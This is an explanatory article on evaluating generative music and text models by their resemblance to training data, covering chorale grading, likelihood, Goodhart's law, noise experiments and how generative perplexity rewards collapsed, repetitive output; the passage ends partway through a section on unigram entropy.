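# When generative models are scored on their resemblance to training data instead of on quality

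## How a training corpus comes to stand in for quality

A generative model is a program that learns from a set of examples, its corpus, and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images or music. It is harder to test than a program that sorts photographs of cats from those of dogs, which is right or wrong each time. A new melody has no correct version to check it against, as Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*. Researchers therefore often measure how closely the statistics of the output match those of real examples. The property they want, such as musical quality, is the target, and the number they compute in its place is the proxy.

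*Bach or Mock?* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) grades computer-generated chorales by how closely they resemble those of Johann Sebastian Bach, which are short hymn settings for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The generated chorales came from a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, trained on 351 of Bach's. The grade covers nine features: scale degrees, note lengths, the melodic intervals of each of the four voices, chord types, repeated passages, and the parallel fifths and octaves that students of this style learn to avoid. For each feature, the researchers compared a histogram for the chorale being graded with one for Bach's chorales taken together. They measured the difference by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one histogram into the other. The grade is a weighted sum of the nine distances, so lower is better.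 Bach's own chorales had a median grade of 4.91 and the generated ones 8.94. The generated chorales did worse on every feature, and worst on parallels.

### From good music to one number

People want such a model to write good chorales. Lerch and colleagues call aesthetic quality possibly the most common aim of evaluation in this field, and arguably the hardest to define. The evaluation therefore relies on three substitutions, each of which is reasonable but loses something. Bach's chorales stand in for good chorales because musicians think highly of them. Nine histograms then stand in for Bach's chorales, and a weighted sum stands in for the histograms.

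A corpus of Bach's chorales excludes every good chorale by anyone else, so a fine setting in a richer harmonic language would grade badly. The corpus reflects Bach's habits as well as his merits, and a distance measure cannot separate the two. Because the distance is measured from the pooled corpus, Bach's own pieces do not score zero. Each differs somewhat from the average of them all, and a generated piece can score better by being more typical. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Music Knowledge in Continual Dataset Augmentation for Music Generation*, used the same grade to decide which of a model's own chorales to add to its training data. They set the threshold at 5.87, so any chorale they added had a better grade than a quarter of Bach's, which does not mean that it was better music.

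The histograms lose most of the order of the notes. Shuffling a melody leaves its pitch histogram unchanged. *Moonlight in Latent Space* (2026) measures this loss in Beethoven's "Moonlight" Sonata, comparing each movement with a machine-decoded version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the third movement, the frequencies of single notes differed by only 0.017, while those of three-note runs differed by 0.499. Much of the second figure is an artefact of short samples, since two random sequences with the same note frequencies already differ by 0.288, but 0.211 remains. The chorale grade recovers some order by measuring intervals and repeated passages, but it has no feature for the plan of keys across a piece or the strength of the metre.

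Adding up the distances lets a good result on one feature offset a poor result on another. Fang and colleagues gave every feature a weight of one except parallel errors, which weigh more the more often they occur, so clean part-writing can offset an aimless tune. A sum can also rank systems differently from listeners. *Pianoroll-Event* (2026), a study of ways to encode scores for a generator, combines three statistics (how many notes sound together, how steady the rhythm is, and how well the notes keep to a scale) into one similarity score. It tested four rival encodings on a small language model, and the one with the highest similarity, 54.36, also pleased 30 musically trained listeners most. The runner-up, at 51.08, pleased them least. Its mean rating was 1.83, below the 1.97 of an encoding whose similarity was only 34.86, though with ten samples per model the gap between those ratings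 may be noise.

### Distributions, and the distances between them

The scores for music, text and images share a few ideas from probability. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and these add up to 1. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a chorale in C major has 60 Cs, 25 F sharps and 15 G flats, so its pitch distribution is 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Many music models repeatedly compute such a distribution over the possible next notes and draw one note from it.

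Cross-entropy measures how well those predictions fit real music. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each note in a real piece, changing the sign, and averaging the results. Suppose that after a certain chord the corpus continues with G half the time, and with A and B a quarter of the time each. In base 2, a probability of one half contributes 1 bit and one quarter contributes 2. A model that predicts exactly these proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that gives G and A a quarter each and B a half has a cross-entropy of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits.

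Training usually means adjusting the network to lower a number called the loss. For keyboard works, *Generative Modeling of Bach-Style Symbolic Music* (Yu, Lee and Huang, 2026) defines the loss over a sequence of 32 notes as the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the right key out of 88. The "right" key is the one Bach wrote, so the corpus is the standard of quality from the first step of training, before anyone grades an output.

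Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the cross-entropy. In base 2, a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits gives a perplexity of about 2.8, and 1.75 bits gives about 3.4. A model with a perplexity of 2.8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely notes, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that a perfect model would avoid, which in the example is 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits. Its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose Bach closed his phrases with two cadences, equally often, and a model produces only one of them. The divergence from corpus to model is infinite, because the model gives no probability to a cadence that Bach used. The divergence from model to corpus is 1 bit, because the model produces only a cadence that Bach used, but twice as often as he did.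 Now suppose Bach used a single cadence and the model uses another, which he never wrote, half the time. The divergence is then 1 bit from corpus to model and infinite from model to corpus. Training on cross-entropy lowers the divergence from corpus to model, which penalizes omissions much more heavily than additions.

Counting works poorly for recordings and pictures, because no two are ever quite the same. Researchers instead pass each item through a network already trained for another task, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar items tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If one chorale is at (0.9, 0.1), another at (0.8, 0.2) and a piano rag at (0.1, 0.7), the chorales are about 0.14 apart and the rag is 1.0 from the first chorale. Scores such as the Fréchet distance then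 compare the distribution of embeddings for the generated items with the distribution for the real ones. The embedding is one more substitute, this time for the item itself, so a flaw that doesn't change the embedding cannot affect the score.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy may track its target well enough until someone starts to optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply in the early 1970s. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest link with incomes. By 1975 many of those links had broken, and the breakdown seemed most extreme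 for the measures the banks had picked. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four variants according to what breaks the link between proxy and goal.

The regressional variant occurs whenever one selects on an imperfect proxy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky error. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an item that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone.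 Similarly, a researcher who generates a thousand chorales and keeps the one with the best grade is selecting partly for histograms that came out well by chance. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, because one can discount the score in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every inexact measure. Both can be right, since discounting corrects the estimate of an item's quality but doesn't remove the error from the measure.

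In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The formula may have been a simplification that was adequate only over the range it was fitted to. The measurements may become wrong, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge was built for. Or the process may be different in that region. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A model that drove its grade far below Bach's 4.91 would produce chorales more average than any Bach wrote, and nobody knows whether a lower grade would still go with better music.

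The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure directly and this does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' marks, which does not help them learn. Similarly, a programmer could lower the grade by splitting notes in finished chorales until their rhythm histograms matched Bach's, but this would not make the music better.

In the adversarial variant, another party has goals of its own. The stock example, which may be legend, comes from colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. If a competition ranked chorale models by grade, an entrant who cared only about winning could submit lightly altered Bach.

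*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the essay in which Garrabrant first proposed the four variants, disputes the grouping on the grounds that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection looks historically sound, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that policy had disturbed, and selection alone does not disturb the relationship. Still, anyone who picks the best of many outputs by score will encounter the regressional variant first.

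How much harm this does depends on how the error in the measure is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and that long tails make the law more likely to hold. Intuitively, if a few possible outputs score far higher than they deserve, a thorough search for high scores will end up selecting from them.

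### Wrong from the start, or wrong under pressure

Goodhart's law covers only some bad proxies. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, insists that it concerns regularities that are genuine until someone tries to use them to control an outcome. For example, sales of wedding rings may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. A correlation that was spurious from the start is a different problem, because it can fail without any intervention.

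A proxy for quality can be inaccurate before anyone optimises for it. One example is the harmony checker in *HHL with a Coherent Fourier Oracle* (2026), a paper on composing with quantum algorithms. The checker rates each pair of neighbouring chords by textbook rules, and it passed 97.1% of the system's pairs but only 95.5% of the pairs in 232 Bach chorales. Bach lost points for moving from the dominant chord to the subdominant, which he did for reasons of context but the rules forbid. The paper warns that the figures do not imply anything approaching Bach's musical quality. The system could outscore Bach because the rules were already a poor account of what makes his harmony good.

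In machine translation and summarisation, researchers had long scored a text by how many words it shared with a human reference. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that when they began to train models directly on such scores, the models produced text that maximised the score but was not fluent. Word overlap already had known weaknesses, but training on the score led models to exploit them in a way that ordinary systems had not.

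If researchers compare a score with human judgments on ordinary outputs and find agreement, they have some protection against a proxy that was wrong from the start, but they have learned very little about how the score will behave on outputs that a model has optimised for it. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a proxy was wrong from the start or failed under optimisation. When Liu and colleagues fed well-graded chorales back into training, the grades of new output moved closer to Bach's, but the model's best loss on held-out Bach chorales was no better than without the method (0.846 against 0.841). On listening, they found that the remaining errors tended to lie "along dimensions not measured by the grading function", including excessive changes of key, weak metre and unmusical repetition. Selection by grade may have encouraged those faults, or they may have been there all along.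 The paper does not compare how often they occurred with and without the selection.

### Why researchers use these scores anyway

Fang and colleagues give the usual reasons for not relying on human listeners alone. Listening tests take time and money, so researchers cannot run one after every change to a model, and the tests differ so much in design that their results are hard to compare. A resemblance score takes minutes to compute, needs no judges and is the same each time for the same files, which is why such scores appear in current results tables. *Via Score to Performance* (2025), a paper on generating whole songs, lists KL divergence and Fréchet audio distance under the heading "Distribution Match", beside automatic ratings of how pleasing the music is.

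For some purposes, resemblance to the corpus is also close to being the goal itself. Lerch and colleagues say that the variety of a model's output should match that of its training data, which a listener who hears one clip at a time cannot easily check. The crudest failure is collapse, in which a model produces only a few different outputs, or just one. Yu and colleagues saw this in their simplest model, which often settled on repeating the last note, producing a single prolonged tone. After they barred its two most likely choices, a repeat and a rest, it began to alternate between C and D. Almost any comparison with Bach's note statistics would expose such output.

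*Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026) reports distances between generated melodic lines and a corpus of 20 human pieces. It also states that these distances have no estimate of uncertainty and cannot establish human-level quality.

The scores sometimes agree with listeners. Fang and colleagues asked listeners to pick the real Bach from pairs of chorales, one real and one generated. Choosing by grade was right 92.6% of the time, and the experts among the listeners were right 86.7% of the time. Only five experts took part, with three pairs each, so they gave 13 correct answers out of 15, which is far too few to show that the grade beats them. The result does show that the grade reflects a real difference between Bach's chorales and the generated ones. *Counterpoint by Convolution* (2019) compares two ways of sampling music from a model of Bach's chorales. The method that did better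 on log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the music, also did better with paid online raters, who did not reliably distinguish its samples from Bach's own. The raters gave 96 ratings of a dozen short excerpts. They were asked which of two excerpts was more Bach-like, so they too were judging resemblance.

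## Likelihood of held-out data

The chorale grade depends on nine chosen features, but a more general measure of distributional match needs only the model's probabilities. Researchers keep some real examples out of training and then compute the model's cross-entropy on them. A low value means the model gave high probability to real examples it could not have memorised. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this number, the held-out or validation loss, as the main metric during the training of language models.

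### What the loss contains

Let P(x) be the probability of an item x in the real data, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The loss on x is −log Q(x). This equals −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)), because the two terms in P(x) cancel. Averaging over real items gives

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(data‖model)

A perfect model's loss would equal the entropy of the data. Nobody knows that entropy for real music or text, so we can't tell from a loss of 4 how far a model is from perfect. But the entropy is the same for any two models tested on the same data, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences.

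The average covers only real items. Bad outputs affect it indirectly, because a model's probabilities add up to 1 and any probability it gives to junk is unavailable for real music. This is why leaving out real music lowers the score much more than adding junk. For example, if one chorale in twenty is in a rare style, and a model gives that style a total probability of one in a million but otherwise matches the data, its divergence is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.000001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999999), or about 0.49 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A second model covers every style in the right proportions but produces junk a fraction w of the time, so its divergence is −ln(1 − w). It can produce junk 39% of the time before it scores as badly as the first. If the first model's probability for the rare style drops to one in a trillion, the second can produce junk 69% of the time before their scores match.

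*How (not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) concludes that maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, is the wrong objective when the only purpose is to produce realistic samples. A model too simple to fit the data will spread its probability over every kind of example and the gaps between them, which would explain why networks trained this way sometimes produce sequences unlike anything in the corpus. Huszár proposes KL(model‖data), the reverse of the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, as an idealised measure of how realistic samples look. His argument assumes that people judge an item by how much it surprises them, and that their expectations match the real distribution. The measure is impractical because it requires the real probability of each generated item, and researchers have only a collection of real examples.

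Neither direction of the KL divergence can distinguish a model that writes unrealistic text from one that writes the same dull text repeatedly, as Li, Lan and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*. They show that KL(model‖data) combines two quantities that researchers could report separately: the average log-probability of the model's samples under the real distribution, which they treat as quality, and the model's entropy, which they treat as diversity. In practice the real distribution is unknown, so a second model has to stand in for it, as in generative perplexity.

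### A model that mostly produces noise

How bad can the outputs be while the loss stays good? Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, answer with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good image model p and a source of white noise q. Build a third model that draws each image from p with probability 0.01 and from q with probability 0.99, so that 99 in 100 of its images are noise. Its probability for a real image x is 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x), which is at least 0.01p(x). Therefore

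−ln(0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100

The loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, regardless of image size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the losses of competing models can differ by thousands of nats. For a 15-second music clip that a model generates in 750 steps, the increase is at most 4.61/750, or about 0.006 nats per step, which raises the perplexity per step by about 0.6%.

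The penalty is small because the choice between music and noise occurs once per clip. If the model chose again at every step, the bound on the penalty would be 4.61 nats per step, or about 3,450 per clip. A model that predicts one note at a time can reproduce the once-per-clip mixture. Its first prediction is nearly all noise, but each real note that follows is evidence that the clip is music. If p predicts each real note one nat better than q does, the weight on p passes one half after five notes and 99% after ten.

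For the same reason, Theis and colleagues do not dismiss likelihood. A model that classifies a picture or fills in a missing part of it starts from real data, where the weight on the good component is close to 1, so the mixture would do these tasks almost as well as p alone. It fails when it has to generate a sample from scratch, which is what people usually want from a music generator.

An ordinary model can have a less obvious version of this mixture's fault. Suppose a model puts 0.6% of its probability on wrong notes at every step and is otherwise perfect. It also loses about 0.006 nats per step, and the chance that a 750-step clip contains no wrong note is 0.994^750, or about 1%.

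Good samples can also come with a poor likelihood. A lookup table that returns random training images produces convincing pictures but assigns zero probability to unseen ones. Adding imperceptible noise to each stored image makes the loss finite but still very poor. Theis and colleagues put such a table into the mixture in place of the white noise. The model then produces realistic images 99% of the time, and its loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats. Mixing can therefore make a good model's samples nearly perfect or terrible with almost no change in its loss.

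These constructed examples do not prove that loss and sample quality diverge among the models people actually train. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with a better likelihood produced samples that fooled human observers more often. That experiment used small image patches, and every model in it was trained to maximise likelihood, so the link may not hold across models trained in different ways.

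Some generators produce samples but no probabilities. Researchers used to estimate a likelihood for these with a Parzen window estimate, which places a narrow bell curve on each of about 10,000 samples and scores held-out data against the sum of the curves. Theis and colleagues tested this method on pictures of handwritten digits. Real training images, used as if a model had generated them, scored 243 nats. A crude generator that returned one of 10,000 averages of similar training images scored higher, at 313 nats. Its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, so in this test the estimate failed to measure likelihood as well as quality.

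### Why the most probable text is dull

If random samples from a model are poor, an obvious remedy is to look for its most probable output. The simplest method, greedy decoding, picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tried both methods with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of held-out web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then computed GPT-2's perplexity on the continuations and counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

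| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random draws from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

GPT-2 assigns a far higher probability to text from beam search than to text people write, yet the beam search text is bland and repetitive. The repetition reinforces itself because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. When tokens are drawn at random instead, tens of thousands of unsuitable ones each have a small probability, but together they turn up often enough to make a passage incoherent, like the wrong notes in the example above.

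Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. It brought the perplexity of the generated text close to that of human text and nearly eliminated the loops. But it gives every token outside the set a probability of zero, so a single unusual word in a held-out text would make the loss infinite.

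Part of the explanation is that the most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its chance is below one in 10²², and a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, even a perfect model's single most probable text could be quite unlike the texts in its corpus. Holtzman and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary writing keeps moving to less probable and more informative words because people avoid stating the obvious. They expected the problem to persist in larger models trained in the same way.

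A better search does not remove it either. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) lists studies in which beam search produced worse text when it kept more candidates. Many of those researchers blamed a bias in the models towards short sentences. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data. When they dropped the model's attention to repeated words during training, it produced far fewer loops. That experiment explains the loops better than the blandness, which the coin example would predict even for a corpus without repetition.

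The same problem occurs in music. The keyboard model of Yu and colleagues often ended up repeating its last note, which was probable at each step but made the continuation as a whole worthless.

### Noise that lowers the loss of music

A probable item need not be good, but damaging a piece of music might still be expected to make it less probable. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the music. When two models are compared on the same data, the data's entropy cancels out of the difference in loss. It does not cancel in this test, because the original and damaged versions have different entropies.

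They used four versions of MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, with between 300 million and 3.3 billion parameters. MusicGen works on audio that another network has converted into tokens, with 50 steps for each second of sound. Each test clip lasted 15 seconds, or 750 steps. At the 5-second mark the researchers replaced part of the music with white noise of matching loudness, lasting 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. The music came from three sources:

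- 20 songs from MusicGen's training corpus
- 140 clips generated by the smallest MusicGen model under a range of settings
- 78 classical pieces from ASAP, a collection outside the training corpus

The shortest noise hardly changed the total loss. Longer noise lowered it below the loss of the undamaged clip, and the loss fell further as the noise grew longer. Across about 78 combinations of model, dataset and noise length, the correlation between noise length and change in loss was below −0.85 (p < 0.001). When the researchers pooled the results by length, which left six points, it was below −0.91 (p < 0.05). The combinations reuse the same songs, so they are not independent tests, but the direction was consistent.

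Li and colleagues repeated the test on YuE, an open song generator with a billion parameters. On its training songs and the classical pieces, the correlation was below −0.90 (p < 0.01). On music that YuE itself had generated, they found no significant correlation with length, although every clip with noise in it had a lower loss than its clean version.

The demonstration page for *When Noise Lowers the Loss* gives the losses of individual clips before and after two seconds of noise were added. A Beethoven recording went from 4.00 to 3.80, a generated clip from 6.15 to 5.89, and a training song from 6.25 to 6.00. The undamaged clips differ from one another by much more. Three classical pieces MusicGen had not trained on had losses between 3.46 and 4.49, compared with 6.04 to 6.25 for three songs it had trained on. A likely reason is that solo piano is easier to predict than a full arrangement,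 which is unrelated to the quality of the music.

Li and colleagues then followed the loss step by step and found three stages. For about the first 100 milliseconds of noise, the loss spikes because the noise does not fit the music before it. The loss then drops and stays low until the noise ends, almost regardless of the preceding music. When the music resumes, the loss fluctuates around its original level. They also located these stages automatically by smoothing the curve and marking where the difference in loss crossed zero. They call the pattern the Context Amnesia Effect because they think the model loses effective access to the earlier music.

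White noise may be easier to predict than music, though, and Li and colleagues say that the regularity of some noise makes it so. The model could then have a low loss because it predicted a monotonous sound accurately, without having lost any context. The unstable predictions after the noise are better evidence of lost context than the low loss during it. Even if the model is working properly, the loss is still a poor measure of musical quality. If music scores well for being easy to predict, a dull piece will score better than an inventive one.

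The researchers' shuffling test avoids the problem because it keeps the same musical material and changes only its order. They shuffled segments of ten lengths, from one step to 200 steps (4 seconds). Shuffling short segments made the loss spike sharply, while shuffling long ones disrupted the musical form but left the total loss close to that of the original. The test supports a narrower claim than the noise test, since the loss did not fall. It suggests that the loss rises with local disorder but barely changes with disorder over several seconds. Rearranging long segments may also create few abrupt joins, which would limit the number of steps at which the loss could rise. The paper reports no listening test of how much worse the rearranged music sounded.

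The demonstration page includes further tests whose results are harder to attribute to easily predicted material, but each shows only one example. Changing the loudness of half the notes in a piece lowered its loss from 6.46 to 6.01, and changing the structure of 80% of it lowered the loss to 6.09. Deleting 40% of its rhythm lowered the loss to 6.05, though added silence could explain that drop. Li and colleagues suggest using the shape of the loss curve, especially the first spike, instead of its average. They have shown that the spike marks a sudden break, but not yet that it separates good compositions from bad ones.

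### Does a lower loss mean greater ability?

The case for held-out loss is strongest in language, where researchers can compare it with scores on tests with right answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which models with equal loss tended to do equally well on tasks, even if they differed in size or amount of training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes trained with different methods of getting more out of a limited corpus. It plotted average accuracy on five language tests against held-out loss, and every run fell on a single curve.

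The researchers found the same for harder tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Small models get almost nothing right on these tests, so they measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers. That result is weaker evidence of ability because it compares one likelihood with another.

Held-out loss also tracks accuracy less closely when models have similar losses. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used models of 150 million parameters, all seven training methods that altered the text beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%. The method with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, at 42.9%. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to one or two percentage points of accuracy, little more than the noise in the tests at that model size.

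These findings do not conflict with the argument of Theis and colleagues. A test question is real text, so it moves the model towards its good component, just as the first notes of a real clip do. Held-out loss can therefore predict how a model answers questions without predicting what it writes unprompted.

Models with the same loss can perform differently on tests of ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in missing words in an artificial language. Because they knew its grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to identify hidden grammatical categories from its internal representations. A normally trained model had a loss of 3.204, and its classifier reached 89.9% accuracy. Another model, trained with an extra objective meant to make its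 representations less useful for this task, had a loss of 3.206, but its classifier reached only 83.1%. A lookup table of the exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss, yet its classifier reached only 71.2%.

The loss depends only on a network's output probabilities. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal representations, which a later task may use. Liu and colleagues also found that, at almost the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three artificial datasets. The effects were clearest near the lowest possible loss, which the researchers could not reach on real text with their computing power.

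Work on real text has since found smaller discrepancies. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but three of the five groups of models included cases where a model with lower loss did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a network with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower loss than one with 256 narrow layers after training on the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on tasks. That comparison used training loss, so it is less direct evidence about held-out loss.

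Loss and accuracy can rank models differently because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.99 in 90% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, so its average loss is 0.47 nats. The second gives the right option 0.85 in 85% of cases and 0.15 in the rest, for a loss of 0.42. Selection by loss would pick the second, although it is right less often. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this trade-off and find that a more confident model wins on perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. They also prove that if a Transformer of a certain mathematical class predicts a sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The proof does not show how common such sequences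 are in practice.

Averaging also weakens the link between held-out loss and task results, because it gives decisive tokens the same weight as routine ones. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) weights tokens differently, and its weighted loss correlates better with task results than the plain average does. *SuperValid* (2026) builds synthetic held-out texts around particular abilities and reports that the loss on them tracks task results across model designs and training corpora. Both methods make the loss more useful by adding a judgment about which text matters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts test accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. With models of up to 17 billion parameters, this extrapolated better than first predicting the loss and then converting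 it into accuracy.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theoretical account of why training on likelihood works as well as it does, even though cross-entropy can predict task performance poorly. The account centres on coverage, the probability that a model places on high-quality responses. Training on likelihood tends to produce good coverage, and coverage improves sooner than cross-entropy does. Coverage matters because developers seldom use a model's raw samples. They train the model further, or generate many responses and keep the best, and both methods require the model to produce good responses occasionally. Even the model that produces noise 99% of the time would have a 63% chance of producing at least one good sample in 100 draws, and a more than 99% chance in 500. A person or another score must then identify the good sample.

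## Scoring generated text with a second model

To compute held-out loss, researchers need the probability that a model gives to a whole text. An ordinary language model provides this directly, because it writes from left to right and gives a probability for each token in turn. The most common kind of diffusion language model instead starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order, over a series of steps. Many sequences of steps can produce the same text, and the text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, which are far too numerous to add up.

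Developers can compute a lower bound on the log-probability instead. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that the gap between the bound and the true value varies with the design of the model and is usually impossible to compute, so a model with a better bound may not be the better model. Most researchers in this field therefore pass the generated text to a second model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts that text. The result is the generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

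1. Generate a set of texts without a prompt, often about a thousand of them.
2. Run each text through the scorer, usually GPT-2 Large, and record the probability it gives to each token after the ones before it.
3. Compute the perplexity from these probabilities, taking all tokens and texts together.

A lower score counts as better. GPT-2 Large is a convenient scorer because researchers often train small diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

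### Why collapse gets the best score

Let G(x) be the probability that the generator produces a text x, and R(x) the probability that the scorer gives it. The average of −log R(x) over generated texts is

cross-entropy = entropy of the generator + KL(generator‖scorer)

The first term in held-out loss was the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model tested. Here the first term is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its output is. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, note that this term differs between generators. A generator can therefore improve its score by producing less varied text, even if it gets no closer to the scorer's distribution.

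Suppose a scorer gives the only three possible texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that produces them in those proportions has a cross-entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats. A generator that always produces the first text has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, and one halfway between the two has 0.86 nats. Collapsing to the first text raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.69 nats but lowers the entropy from 1.03 nats to 0, so the perplexity improves from 2.8 to 2.0.

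The same holds for any number of texts. The cross-entropy is an average of −log R(x), weighted by the generator's probabilities, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged. A generator therefore gets the best score by always producing the scorer's most probable text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that every step from a faithful generator towards this one improves the score. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, those steps lead towards the bland, looping passages that Holtzman and colleagues got from beam search.

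### A rounding error that looked like progress

Researchers knew early on that the score was easy to manipulate. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), which introduced a diffusion model called SEDD, warns that simple annealing, which makes sampling less random, can "hack" the score. The paper therefore used no annealing, and reported that SEDD outperformed GPT-2 by a factor of six to eight with 2,048 steps. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) then found that SEDD repeated itself more as the number of steps rose. This was unexpected, because more steps should have brought the output closer to what the model had learned.

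*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traced the problem to rounding. To choose a token, the software added a random number to each candidate's log-probability and took the highest total. It would choose an improbable token only if that token's random number was very large. In 32-bit arithmetic these numbers could not exceed about 16.6, so the software chose improbable tokens too rarely. The effect was similar to lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

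In a test with eight samples, 32-bit sampling gave a generative perplexity of 31.24 and 64-bit sampling gave 126.11. When the researchers imposed the 32-bit limit on the 64-bit version, the score fell to 28.64, which confirmed that the limit had caused the gap. At close to 50,000 steps, the faulty software had reached scores below 15, and one of its samples was mostly the word "lane". With the error corrected, the diffusion models scored around 100, while a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training data scored below 40. Nobody had exploited the metric on purpose, and the error had gone unnoticed partly because it made the results look better.

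### Word entropy as a safeguard

Researchers now usually also report unigram entropy to catch repetitive output. They count how often each token occurs in a sample, convert the counts to proportions and compute the entropy. A text that keeps repeating "lane" gets a low value. Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean of 5.43 nats on held-out OpenWebText, with half of the texts between 5.37 and 5.55.

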